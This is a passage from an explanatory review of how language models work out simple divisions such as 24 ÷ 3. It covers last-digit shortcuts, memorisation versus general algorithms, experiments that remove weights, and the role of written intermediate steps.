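If 24 ÷ 3 has no remainder, 3 times the quotient must end in 4. The products of 3 and the digits 0 to 9 end in 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4 and 7. Each ending occurs once, and 4 comes from 3 × 8, so the quotient must end in 8. The products of 4 and the same digits end in 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, 0, 4, 8, 2 and 6. Both 4 × 1 and 4 × 6 end in 4, so for 24 ÷ 4 the quotient could end in 1 or 6.

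In general, the number of possible last digits is the greatest common divisor of 10 and the divisor's last digit. A second route that estimates the quotient's size would have to settle the rest:

| Divisor ends in | Possible last digits of the quotient | Example | Largest error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | One | 24 ÷ 3: 8 | Just under 5 |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Two | 24 ÷ 4: 1 or 6 | Just under 2.5 |
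| 5 | Five | 35 ÷ 5: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 | Just under 1 |
| 0 | Ten | 240 ÷ 30: any digit | Just under 0.5 |

The last-digit route therefore gives a single last digit for the answer only when the divisor ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. For 24 ÷ 3, the candidates are 8, 18, 28 and so on, so any estimate between 3 and 13 would identify 8 as the answer. For 24 ÷ 4, the candidates are 1, 6, 11 and so on, so the estimate has to be between 3.5 and 8.5 to identify 6. When the divisor ends in 0, the last digits don't help.

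A single entry in such a table would also work for 54 ÷ 3 = 18 and 104 ÷ 13 = 8, so it would be more general than a memorised fact. But it would be less reliable than an addition entry, which always holds. The division entry works only when the division is exact, and the last digits can't show whether it is. A model could still benefit from it if most divisions in its training text are exact.

The swaps in *Modular Arithmetic* suggest a test. Researchers could run a model on 54 ÷ 3, which is 18, and replace the activations of its last-digit neurons with those from 27 ÷ 3, which is 9. If the model has a separate last-digit route, it should print 19. The test would not work on 24 ÷ 3 itself, because changing the last digit from 8 to 9 would look the same as copying the whole answer.

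### Small models that learn only arithmetic

The idea that transformers split arithmetic into parallel streams is older than the work on Claude. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. It reads and writes one digit at a time, starting with the highest. To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, it works as follows:

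1. One head reads the two digits in that column and adds them.
2. Another reads the next column to the right, where the sum may produce a carry, be exactly 9 or do neither.
3. The remaining head checks for a carry one column further to the right.
4. The feed-forward layer combines the three results.

The last step has 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the feed-forward layer has memorised the right digit for each of them, but say they have not proved this by experiment. They have better evidence for the heads. On problems without carries, replacing the output of the adding head with its average raised the model's loss, a measure of its error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

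Quirke and Barez call the work on each digit a parallel stream. These streams are independent, but they don't run at the same time, because the model calculates each answer digit in a separate forward pass. The three heads do run at the same time.

This method fails when a carry has to pass through several columns, as in 445 + 555 = 1000. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, solved the problem with a two-layer model, also with three heads per layer. Accuracy rose from about 99 to 99.9999 percent. The new model also had more training, but its second layer lets it combine earlier results, which a long carry requires.

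Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, extended this approach to division. Their model has one layer, vectors with 512 entries and a feed-forward layer of 2,048 neurons. They trained it for 5,000 steps on batches of 64 problems, or 320,000 problems in total, and tested it on 10,000 problems that it had not seen. With single-digit divisors, its accuracy depended strongly on the number of heads:

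| Heads | Accuracy on division |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 86.2% |
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 100% |

The jump to three heads makes sense if each head reads one pair of digits. To divide 72 by 3, the model first gets 2, the first digit of the answer, from 7 and 3. For the second digit, it needs to compare the divisor with the 2 in 72, the 7 before it and the 2 it has just written. The remainder is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so the second digit is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. The heads can read all three pairs at once, but only after the model has written the first digit.

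Qiu and colleagues report that the heads attend to different digit pairs and that the feed-forward layer combines their outputs. For division, their evidence is the attention patterns and how quickly the model learned each digit. They switched off individual heads only in multiplication, so the roles of the division heads are less certain than those of the heads in Quirke and Barez's addition model.

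They also use the last-digit argument. The model learned the last digit of the quotient sooner than the digits just before it, and they suggest that it could guess this digit from the last digits of the two numbers. For example, if the dividend ends in 4 and the divisor is 6, the quotient can only end in 4 or 9. The argument works only if the division is exact. The examples they print are exact, but they say that they chose each digit at random, which would usually leave a remainder.

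When the divisor had several digits and the dividend had eight, only 1.2 percent of the answers were entirely correct. The second-to-last digit was right 10.5 percent of the time, about as often as a random guess, but the last digit was right 90.5 percent of the time. One would expect this pattern if the model had a separate way of finding the last digit.

But the endings alone can't explain such a high score. Suppose that all the divisions are exact and that every last digit is equally common in the divisors and the quotients. Guessing from the two endings would then be right in

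0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/5 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.63

or 63 percent of cases. The model probably uses other digits as well. Adding layers raised its overall accuracy from 1.2 to 65.1 percent, which suggests that long division needs more successive steps, as long carries do in addition.

A general language model may divide differently for several reasons. A one-layer model has to do all its reading in that layer, whereas Llama 3 8B can spread it over 32. Qiu and colleagues' model also receives each digit separately, while Llama 3 8B reads 24 as one token, so its heads can't attend to the 2 and the 4 separately. And a model that trains only on long random problems rarely sees the same one twice, so memorising answers helps it less than it helps a model whose training text may contain 24 ÷ 3 many times.

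Zhou and colleagues directly tested how much general training matters, although only for addition. When they trained the GPT-2-XL network on sums from scratch, it learned to estimate the size of the answers, but it was less accurate and showed no sign of the waves that encode remainders. Starting the network with the number vectors from a model already trained on ordinary text was alone enough to raise its test accuracy to 100 percent.

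## Is the answer a memorised fact?

Separate routes through the layers could deliver either a stored answer or a calculated one, so their existence doesn't show whether a model has memorised that 24 ÷ 3 is 8. A model could also memorise a last-digit rule that helps with both 24 ÷ 3 and 54 ÷ 3. The account depends on the narrowest meaning of "memorised", rote storage, in which the model has an entry for 24 ÷ 3 that doesn't help with any other problem.

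### What rote storage predicts

Rote storage, partial rules and a general algorithm lead to different expectations:

| | Rote storage | Partial rules | General algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training | Accuracy follows how often the exact problem occurs | Accuracy follows how often problems with the same pattern occur | Frequency matters little once the model has learned the procedure |
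| Problems missing from training | The model can only guess | The model is often right, if enough rules fit | The model is right |
| Removing whatever produces the 8 | Only 24 ÷ 3 fails | Problems with the same patterns suffer too | Almost every division fails |

These predictions are hard to check in a language model. The training text of most models is secret and almost certainly includes 24 ÷ 3, so testing the second row requires other problems or specially built models. Testing the third row would require erasing one division from a model and checking neighbouring ones, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence comes from studies of how often things appear in training data, from small models with controlled training data, and from experiments that remove many weights at once.

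### How many facts a model would need

The 9 × 9 multiplication table has 81 entries, and each implies one exact division. For example, 3 × 8 = 24 gives 24 ÷ 3 = 8, and 8 × 3 = 24 gives 24 ÷ 8 = 3. There are 64 divisions left after excluding the trivial cases, in which the divisor is 1 or equals the dividend.

For dividends from 1 to 300, each divisor b has as many exact divisions as there are multiples of b up to 300. The total is

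300 + 150 + 100 + 75 + 60 + … + 1 = 1,767

So the multiplication table covers only 4.6 percent of them. Leaving out the trivial cases on both sides raises this only slightly, to 5.5 percent (64 out of 1,168).

A large model has more than enough room to store all 1,767 answers. An answer between 1 and 300 takes about 8.2 bits, so a plain list of them takes about 14,500 bits. The initial vector for a single token in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A neural network stores facts less compactly than a list does, but this model has eight billion weights to store them in.

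Training examples are scarcer. School materials often repeat the times table, but 287 ÷ 7 = 41 probably appears rarely. A model could therefore have memorised most of the 64 small divisions and still need another method for the remaining 1,104. Most experiments measure performance on larger numbers, so their results may not apply to 24 ÷ 3.

### Problems that training left out

Researchers who train a model from scratch can withhold some problems from its training data. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) did this with division by 3, ignoring the remainder. It trained an encoder-decoder, a network with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, on numbers up to 200,000. It then measured how many training numbers the network needed to get 90 percent of the withheld ones right, a score it could not reach just by memorising the training problems.

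The numbers appeared in six bases. In bases 6 and 12, which are divisible by 3, the network needed about one-seventh as many training numbers as in bases 8, 10, 16 and 20.

The arithmetic suggests why. One third is two sixths, so dividing by 3 in base 6 means doubling the number and shifting it one place. Each digit of the quotient depends on only two neighbouring digits of the dividend. In base 10, a remainder can carry through the whole number. For example, 1002 ÷ 3 is 334, but 2002 ÷ 3 is 667 with a remainder, so changing the first digit of the dividend changes the last digit of the quotient. The network learned faster in bases that have short rules, whereas memorised answers would have been no help with new numbers in any base.

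New problems can also show the limits of what a network has learned. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a small transformer trained on three-digit multiplication got 99.0 percent of 10,000 random three-digit problems right, but no four-digit ones. A general algorithm should also work on longer numbers, but this isn't quite a fair test of whether the network learned one, because its training included no inputs or outputs of that length.

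Both networks trained on arithmetic alone. Neither had the incentive that a language model has to memorise a few dozen very common problems.

### Common numbers and rare numbers

GPT-J's training text is public, so researchers can count what was in it. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. They defined the performance gap as the model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the cases minus its accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

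They measured frequency in several ways. One was how often the first number appeared anywhere in the text. The others were how often it appeared within five words of the second number, or of the correct answer. With two solved examples in the prompt, the results were as follows (accuracy in percent, gaps in percentage points):

| Operation | Average accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
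|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

A gap of 89.9 points means that GPT-J solved at least 89.9 percent of the multiplications in the most frequent group and at most 10.1 percent of those in the least frequent one. A general multiplication algorithm would be very unlikely to produce such a gap.

The frequency effect is much weaker evidence for rote storage. A number can be common even if the problems containing it are rare, and 24 is common partly because a day has 24 hours. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and 10 × 7 is easier than 83 × 47 by almost any method. Razeghi and colleagues give an example with two numbers of similar size, in which GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. But every multiple of 24 is even, so a model with partial rules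 has only five possible last digits instead of ten. Training would also fit such rules to common numbers first, so they too could produce a frequency effect.

The effect disappeared in another task, converting decades to years. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J got every conversion right, whether the number was common or rare. Converting years to months still showed a gap of 58.7 points between common and rare numbers. Multiplying by 12 is harder than multiplying by 10, which only requires adding a zero. So even this older model could apply a rule to rare numbers when the rule was easy enough.

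Razeghi and colleagues' results undermine an earlier argument against memorisation, though they make no causal claim and didn't test division. GPT-3's developers had searched its training text for their test problems in forms such as "NUM1 + NUM2 =", found few matches, and concluded that the model had probably not memorised the answers. The frequency effects show that training text can influence arithmetic without containing the exact equation.

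### Removing the weights behind recitation

A more direct approach is to damage a model's ability to recite memorised text and see how its arithmetic changes. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2 7B, another model with public training text.

Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error grows when someone nudges its weights in a certain direction. If many kinds of text depend on a direction, its curvature stays high when averaged over a large sample. A memorised passage depends on directions that matter to few other texts, so their average curvature is low. The researchers therefore removed low-curvature directions, in these steps:

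1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded what entered each feed-forward weight matrix and how the error depended on what came out.
2. They split each matrix into components, one for each pair of an input direction and an output direction.
3. They estimated a component's curvature as the product λμ, where λ reflects how strongly the error responds to the output direction and μ how strongly the input direction is active.
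4. In layers 23 to 25, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. (They edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer.)

For instance, if λ could be 3 or 1 and μ could be 4 or 1, the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first alone is 60 percent of the total, so the other three would be removed.

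The edit almost eliminated recitation, left logic intact and had an intermediate effect on arithmetic:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages and quotations | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

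In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave 260 and the edited one 220.

Merullo and colleagues say their results don't establish that the model had memorised its sums. Precise calculation might also need directions that few other texts use, and the edit would remove those too. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe could be such a structure. The test also had no separate result for division. It covered two-digit addition and subtraction, along with broader mathematics benchmarks.

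Other results in the same paper count against the rote explanation, at least for a problem as common as 24 ÷ 3. The edit hardly affected common kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country, but it reduced accuracy on the chief executives of companies by 78 percent. The edited model still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If 24 ÷ 3 = 8 is a stored fact, it is probably a common one, so this edit would be a poor way to find it.

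Merullo and colleagues also tried a method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model forgets a given set of passages. It cut recitation of similar passages to 6 percent, not far from the 3.4 percent of the curvature edit, and did comparable damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Yet on a test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell only from 29.2 to 27.2 percent with this method, compared with 11.6 percent after the curvature edit. A model can therefore lose many memorised passages without losing much arithmetic. (The comparison is imperfect, because this method left 60 percent of well-known quotations intact.)

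### Memorised wrong answers

When a model has both a stored answer to 24 ÷ 3 and a rule for working it out, both give 8, so the output can't show which one the model used. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) separated the two by making models memorise false sums.

They trained four-layer transformers on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 percent of which had a wrong answer. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit, so a model could learn it only by memorising it. One training example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct sum is 7564.

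The models first learned to add. By step 4,000 of training, they gave the correct answer to almost all the false examples, though they had never seen those examples with that answer. Memorisation began only after step 5,000. By the end, the models reproduced nearly all the false answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly.

The models seem to have computed the correct sum and then overridden it. Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer to the false examples. In the second-to-last layer, it showed the correct digit in about half of the cases and the memorised digit in about a tenth, which is roughly what guessing would give. In the last layer, it showed the memorised digit almost every time.

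The models used the same neurons to override the correct answers. Before memorisation, one neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it still followed this pattern, except that its activation for 3536 + 4028 had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics. When they replaced the neurons' activations with those from before memorisation, the models mostly stopped giving the false answers, while their performance on new problems hardly changed.

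This is the clearest case here of a transformer memorising individual arithmetic problems, but it barely resembles a lookup table. It also makes the removal test less conclusive, because erasing a stored 8 might just leave in place rules that already favour 8.

There may also be little to erase. In standard training, each occurrence of "24 / 3 = 8" pushes up the logit of "8" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. At a probability of 0.67 the push is 0.33, and at 0.99 only 0.01. Once the model's rules reliably produce 8, training puts little pressure on it to store the fact separately. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the pressure continued for the false sums because the rules never produced the false answers used in training.

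The order could be different in a language model, which might encounter 24 ÷ 3 thousands of times before it learns any useful rules for division. Du and colleagues acknowledge that some networks memorise first and generalise later. Their models were tiny, learned only addition and had no earlier training on ordinary text.

### Shortcuts between digits

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models learn mappings from a few input digits to one output digit, rather than whole problems or an algorithm. They gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B extra training on between 6,480 and 64,800 multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers. They put spaces between the digits so that each digit was a separate token.

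The models got the first and last digits of their answers right more than 95 percent of the time. On the middle digits of the longer products, their accuracy fell to about 10 percent, no better than chance.

To explain this, Deng and colleagues calculated how good a shortcut each small set of input digits provides. They set all the other digits to zero, multiplied, and counted how often the output digit was still correct. In 27 × 38 = 1026, keeping only the 7 and the 8 gives 56, which has the right last digit. The last digits of the two numbers always determine the last digit of the product, and their leading digits narrow down its first digit. A digit in the middle depends on several products and on carries, so no small set of input digits predicts it well. Accuracy was higher for output digits that had better shortcuts.

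However, this pattern doesn't rule out an algorithm. The models wrote the highest digit first, so they had to work out all the carries before writing it. A model that used a correct procedure but had too few layers to finish it could also get the middle digits wrong.

In another experiment, more relevant to stored facts, they trained the models on altered multiplication rules, under which 13 × 10 might be 520, four times the true product. Accuracy stayed within 3.7 percentage points of that for ordinary multiplication. If the models had relied heavily on products memorised from ordinary text, we would expect them to do clearly better on ordinary multiplication. But the models could also have worked out 130 first and then multiplied it by 4.

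The same analysis shows that a model would have little to memorise if it only had to answer the 81 divisions from the multiplication table. The divisor and the last digit of the dividend determine the quotient in all 36 divisions by 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the 4 where an even divisor has the quotient 5. So 40 of the 81 divisions, including 24 ÷ 3, don't require the tens digit. A model that had memorised only that a last digit of 4 and a divisor of 3 give 8 would seem to have memorised 24 ÷ 3 as a whole, until it was tested on 54 ÷ 3, where the answer is 18. The lookup-table features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which respond to pairs of last digits in additions, are memorised in this broader sense, as patterns rather than whole problems, and so are most of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found.

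### Facts that no rule can predict

The sport an athlete plays is a better example of a memorised fact, because a model can't work it out from the athlete's name. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sport for 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. The first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then look up the athlete, and attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The most important of these heads is in layer 16. When the team replaced everything from that layer on with a simple classifier built from the head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent.

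The problem resembles 24 ÷ 3 in that neither the first name nor the surname is usually enough on its own, just as neither number is. But the experiments on attention heads give no sign that a model looks up the 8 at "3" and then sends it to "=", so researchers can't simply apply this account of factual recall to arithmetic.

### Is 24 ÷ 3 stored separately from 3 × 8?

People who know that 3 × 8 is 24 don't necessarily have a separate memory that 24 ÷ 3 is 8. Psychologists have debated whether adults recall small divisions directly or turn them into multiplications, for example by asking what number times 3 makes 24. This research suggests hypotheses about transformers, but it doesn't show how they work.

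A model that stored multiplication and division facts separately would need 162 entries for the 9 × 9 table, 81 for each operation. If it instead stored groups of related numbers, such as 3, 8 and 24, it would need only 45 entries, because a group like this gives both products (3 × 8 and 8 × 3) and both quotients (24 ÷ 3 and 24 ÷ 8).

Sharing is less straightforward than this count suggests, because feed-forward neurons work in only one direction. A neuron that responds to 3 and 8 by raising the score of 24 can't produce 8 from 24 and 3, since it needs an 8 in its input to respond. Neurons that compare 24 with multiples of 3 would hold part of the times table in their weights, but they needn't be the same neurons that answer "3 × 8 =".

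Some indirect evidence suggests that division shares components with other operations. In GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues found that the effect of the feed-forward layers at the last token peaked in layers 19 and 20 for all four operations. In Llama 3 8B, two of the six division heads are also used for multiplication but not for addition or subtraction, although the multiplication circuit is so large that some overlap is likely anyway.

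*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) trained a model on basic arithmetic. The model learned addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, and finally division. Division may have come last because it builds on multiplication, or just because it is harder. By the end of training, the model correctly answered over 80 percent of problems outside its training examples, across all the operations.

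No published study seems to have tested directly whether a language model uses multiplication facts to divide. Researchers could briefly retrain a model until it answers 3 × 8 with 25, then ask it for 24 ÷ 3 and 25 ÷ 3. If the multiplication and division facts are separate, the model should still answer 24 ÷ 3 with 8. If division draws on the multiplication fact, the model's answer to 24 ÷ 3 should become less certain, and it might now answer 25 ÷ 3 with 8. The researchers would also need to check 4 × 6 and 27 ÷ 3, since the model might have learned to avoid the number 24 or to add 1 to every product.

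## How an immediate answer differs from written steps

A model that prints 8 straight after "24 / 3 =" has only one forward pass in which to find it, whether it recalls a fact or applies rules. A problem such as 9,876 ÷ 12 = 823 is harder to answer this way. It is probably rare in training text, and most people would reach for paper. On paper, it breaks down into three small divisions:

| Divide by 12 | Digit to write | Remainder | Next digit to bring down |
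|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 8 | 98 − 96 = 2 | 7 |
| 27 | 2 | 27 − 24 = 3 | 6 |
| 36 | 3 | 36 − 36 = 0 | None |

If r is the previous remainder and d the next digit, each row divides 10r + d by 12. The remainder is always between 0 and 11 and the digit between 0 and 9, so there are only 120 possible rows. Anyone who knows all 120 can divide a number of any length by 12.

Long division by 3 has only 30 possible steps, one for each combination of a remainder (0, 1 or 2) and a next digit. 24 ÷ 3 is one of these steps (remainder 2, next digit 4), so long division can't break it into anything smaller. To solve it in several steps, a model would need another method, such as counting up in threes to 24.

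### What a written remainder adds

Every token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next forward pass. Suppose Llama 3 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, works out the first remainder, 2, in layer 20. If it doesn't write the 2 down, other positions can use this result only from layer 21 on, which leaves 11 layers for the two remaining divisions. If it does, the next pass receives the 2 as input and can use it in all 32 layers.

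Even if the model wrote only the three digits and three remainders, it would go through six passes, or up to 192 layers in a row, before giving its final answer. Each pass would also be much simpler, since it would need only one row of the table.

To answer "9876 / 12 =" immediately, Llama 3 8B has to produce all of 823 in one pass, because 823 is a single token. A model with single-digit tokens has one pass for each digit of the answer. After writing the 8, it can read that digit but has not written the remainder, so it has to work out 98 − 8 × 12 again before it can find the next digit, 2.

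Written steps can also hide uncertainty and carry errors forward. If the model gives a remainder of 2 a probability of 60 percent and writes it, the token "2" is the same as it would be at 100 percent. Later passes can still use the vectors that produced it, which may reflect the uncertainty. If the model writes 3 by mistake, the next row becomes 37 ÷ 12, and the answer comes out as 831 with a remainder of 4 even if every later step is correct.

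### Could a fixed number of layers be enough?

Each remainder in long division depends on the one before it, so it is tempting to conclude that a fixed number of layers can't handle long numbers. But there are other ways to divide. Since 12 is three-quarters of 16,

1/12 = 1/16 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …)

Multiplying both sides by 9,876 gives

9,876 ÷ 12 = 617.25 + 154.31 + 38.58 + 9.64 + 2.41 + 0.60 + …

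These six terms add up to about 822.8, which rounds to 823. No term depends on another, so a machine with enough parts could calculate all six at the same time and then add them up.

Computer scientists study such methods using threshold circuits, networks of simple gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, without the number of gates growing too fast. *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (Hesse, Allender and Barrington, 2014) restates their main theorem of 2002, that division is in a uniform version of this class. "Uniform" means that an efficient procedure can construct the circuit for each input length.

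*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites proofs that TC⁰ circuits can simulate transformers with a fixed number of layers, given certain limits on their size and numerical precision. This sets only an upper limit on what transformers can do. They might be able to do less, so the proofs do not show that a transformer can divide. The same paper gives a tighter upper limit for transformers that store every number with a fixed count of bits, placing them in AC⁰, a class without threshold gates that is too weak to divide numbers of unlimited length.

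These theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer, so they hardly matter for 24 ÷ 3. For any limited set of problems, a single feed-forward layer could in principle have one neuron for each pair of numbers. The theorems also don't cover training, which may never find a method that the network could carry out.

The theoretical case for written steps is clearer when a problem has many nested operations. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that transformers of limited depth would have extreme difficulty evaluating arbitrary arithmetic expressions without written steps, assuming that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Researchers have not proved that assumption.

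A few written steps don't remove this limit. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), transformers stay within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This is because a circuit can try every possible chain of steps in parallel. With two possible tokens per step and an input of 1,024 symbols, ten steps allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 chains, a manageable number. Long division takes far more steps for long inputs, because it needs a row for every digit.

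### Training with steps that disappear

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network failing to learn a task it is capable of doing. The team trained small transformers, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, to multiply two four-digit numbers. When the training data contained only problems and answers, the network got under 1 percent of the products right, although about 81 percent of the individual digits were correct. A network with 12 layers did no better.

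The researchers then trained the same two-layer design on problems with written working. For 12 × 34, the working before the answer would be 48 + 360 (408). In each round of training, they removed another eight tokens from the beginning of the working, until none was left. This network solved 100 percent of the test problems without writing any working.

So two layers were enough, and the network trained only on answers had failed to learn the right calculation. That calculation needs a running value for each column. For 12 × 34 it goes as follows:

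1. The units column is 2 × 4 = 8, so the digit is 8.
2. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over.
3. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, so the digit is 4.

Linear probes could read these running values much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. In the successful network's first layer, each attention head reads a pair of digits and stores information about their product at one of the earlier tokens. Heads in the second layer then retrieve this information from those tokens as needed.

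In a further experiment, Bai and colleagues trained the network to predict the running values as well as the answer, without ever showing it written steps. It reached 99 percent accuracy.

Two details limit the comparison with 24 ÷ 3. The successful network still writes its answer one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit, so it runs eight forward passes and can use the digits it has already produced. Training on answers alone also doesn't always fail this badly, since Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95 percent accuracy on multiplication after fine-tuning.

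They blame the failure on long-range dependency, meaning that the middle digits of a product depend on many distant input digits. Wei (2026) disputes this in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arguing that the dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in the tests.

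This result is impressive, but the grid already contains the products of the individual digits, and the network repeats its update about 4,100 times for the longest numbers. Wei also trained it on the correct next state of the grid, much as Bai and colleagues trained theirs on written steps or running values. Whatever explains the failures, all three successful networks learned from intermediate results.

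Neither paper tested division. Writing the lowest digit first helps in multiplication because carries move from low digits to high ones. In long division, remainders move from high digits to low ones, so the usual order of writing is already convenient.

The experiment by Bai and colleagues also makes it harder to infer, from a lack of visible working, that a language model recalled its answer. A model could learn to divide from texts in which people wrote out their steps, and later do the same work internally.

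### When does the answer take shape?

Written steps might also contribute little to the answer, because a model could settle on it while reading the problem and then write working that leads to it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote a series of short equations, including B = 5 and A = 1 + 5, and ended with A = 6.

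The researchers trained linear probes to read the values of A and B at every layer and token position. They concluded that models work out both values while writing. However, an earlier version of the same paper, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), had concluded that models solve single-step subproblems, such as B = 2 + 3, *before* they start writing. The table gives the best probe accuracy before the first written step, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B:

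| Version | B (one step) | A (two steps) |
|---|---|---|
| First posted December 2024, figures from the April 2025 revision | 99.7% | 54.7% |
| 2026 | 50.5% | 17.9% |

The most likely reason for the difference is a change in the probe test. In the 2026 version, an equation such as 2 + 3 never appeared in both the training and the test problems. The earlier version describes its problems only as unique, which would allow the same equation to appear in many of them. There are 110 additions and subtractions of two digits with a single-digit result, so each would appear about 90 times in 10,000 training problems. A probe could then learn that 2, 3 and a plus sign go with 5, even if the model had not added them yet. This would make the newer figures more reliable, although other changes between the versions may have contributed to the difference.

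The two versions agree better on what determines the final answer. In the earlier one, the researchers replaced the model's vectors at the end of the equation for B with those from a different problem. The final answer changed every time if the model then wrote its own working, but never if they forced it to keep the original working. In the 2026 version, swapping vectors in the written part often changed the answer, while swapping those in the problem had a limited effect.

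The model also seems to reuse its written results instead of calculating them again. When Qwen2.5-7B produced the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", its output depended strongly on the vectors at "B = 5" and hardly at all on those at "B = 2 + 3". A model doing long division would need to use its written remainders in the same way.

Writing down one result first can make a model much more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B was right 77.8 percent of the time when Kudo and colleagues had it give A directly, and 99.5 percent of the time when it first wrote the value of B.

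This research is less informative about 24 ÷ 3, which is a single step. The problems involved only single-digit addition and subtraction, and Kudo and colleagues caution that models may behave differently on tasks too simple to need written reasoning. A model also doesn't much need to compute B early when it is about to write B down, so the figure of 50.5 percent doesn't measure how well it could answer B in one pass if it had to.

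### Intermediate results that never become text

A model can also compute an intermediate result without writing it. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied expressions with two operations, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and told the model to print only the result. They took the vector at "=" from a problem such as 3 + (6 − 2) and inserted it into a run on 0 + (0 − 0). An output of 4 from the second run meant that the vector contained the intermediate result, and an output of 7 meant that it contained the final one.

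Both results began to appear at "=" from around layer 31 of 48, but the pattern depended on the expression. These are the 32 types they tested, with the ones in which the division comes first:

| Intermediate result at "=" | Number of types | Types that start with the division |
|---|---|---|
| Appears, then fades as the final result takes over | 9 | a + (b ÷ c) |
| Becomes more readable together with the final result | 16 | (a ÷ b) + c, (a ÷ b) × c, (a ÷ b) ÷ c, a × (b ÷ c), a ÷ (b ÷ c) |
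| Hardly changes | 7 | (a ÷ b) − c, a − (b ÷ c) |

For 5 + (24 ÷ 3), we would therefore expect an 8 to appear at "=" and then be replaced by 13. For 20 − (24 ÷ 3), the 8 might never become readable, even though a person would see both as two-step problems.

One weakness of this method is that the later layers of the second run could finish the calculation themselves, using operands in the inserted vector. The logit lens, which skips those layers, showed similar trends, so this probably doesn't fully explain the results.

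It is less certain that the model *uses* the intermediate results. To test this, Li and colleagues disrupted attention heads that supply layer 33 at "=", where the two intermediate results of (a − b) + (c − d) are easiest to read. The table shows how often the results were readable:

| Heads disrupted | a − b | c − d | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| 16 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
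| 32 | 27% | 21% | 26% |

They read the drop in the last column as evidence that the final result depends on the intermediate ones. But disrupting 16 heads already did nearly all the damage to the final result, while the intermediate results remained almost as readable as before. These heads may also supply operands that the model uses to compute the final result without relying on the intermediate ones.

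Li and colleagues conclude that neither memory nor reasoning accurately describes what the model does. A model can have an unwritten 8 in its residual stream and use it in a larger calculation, but we can't tell from this whether the 8 came from a stored fact or from partial rules.

### Explanations after the answer

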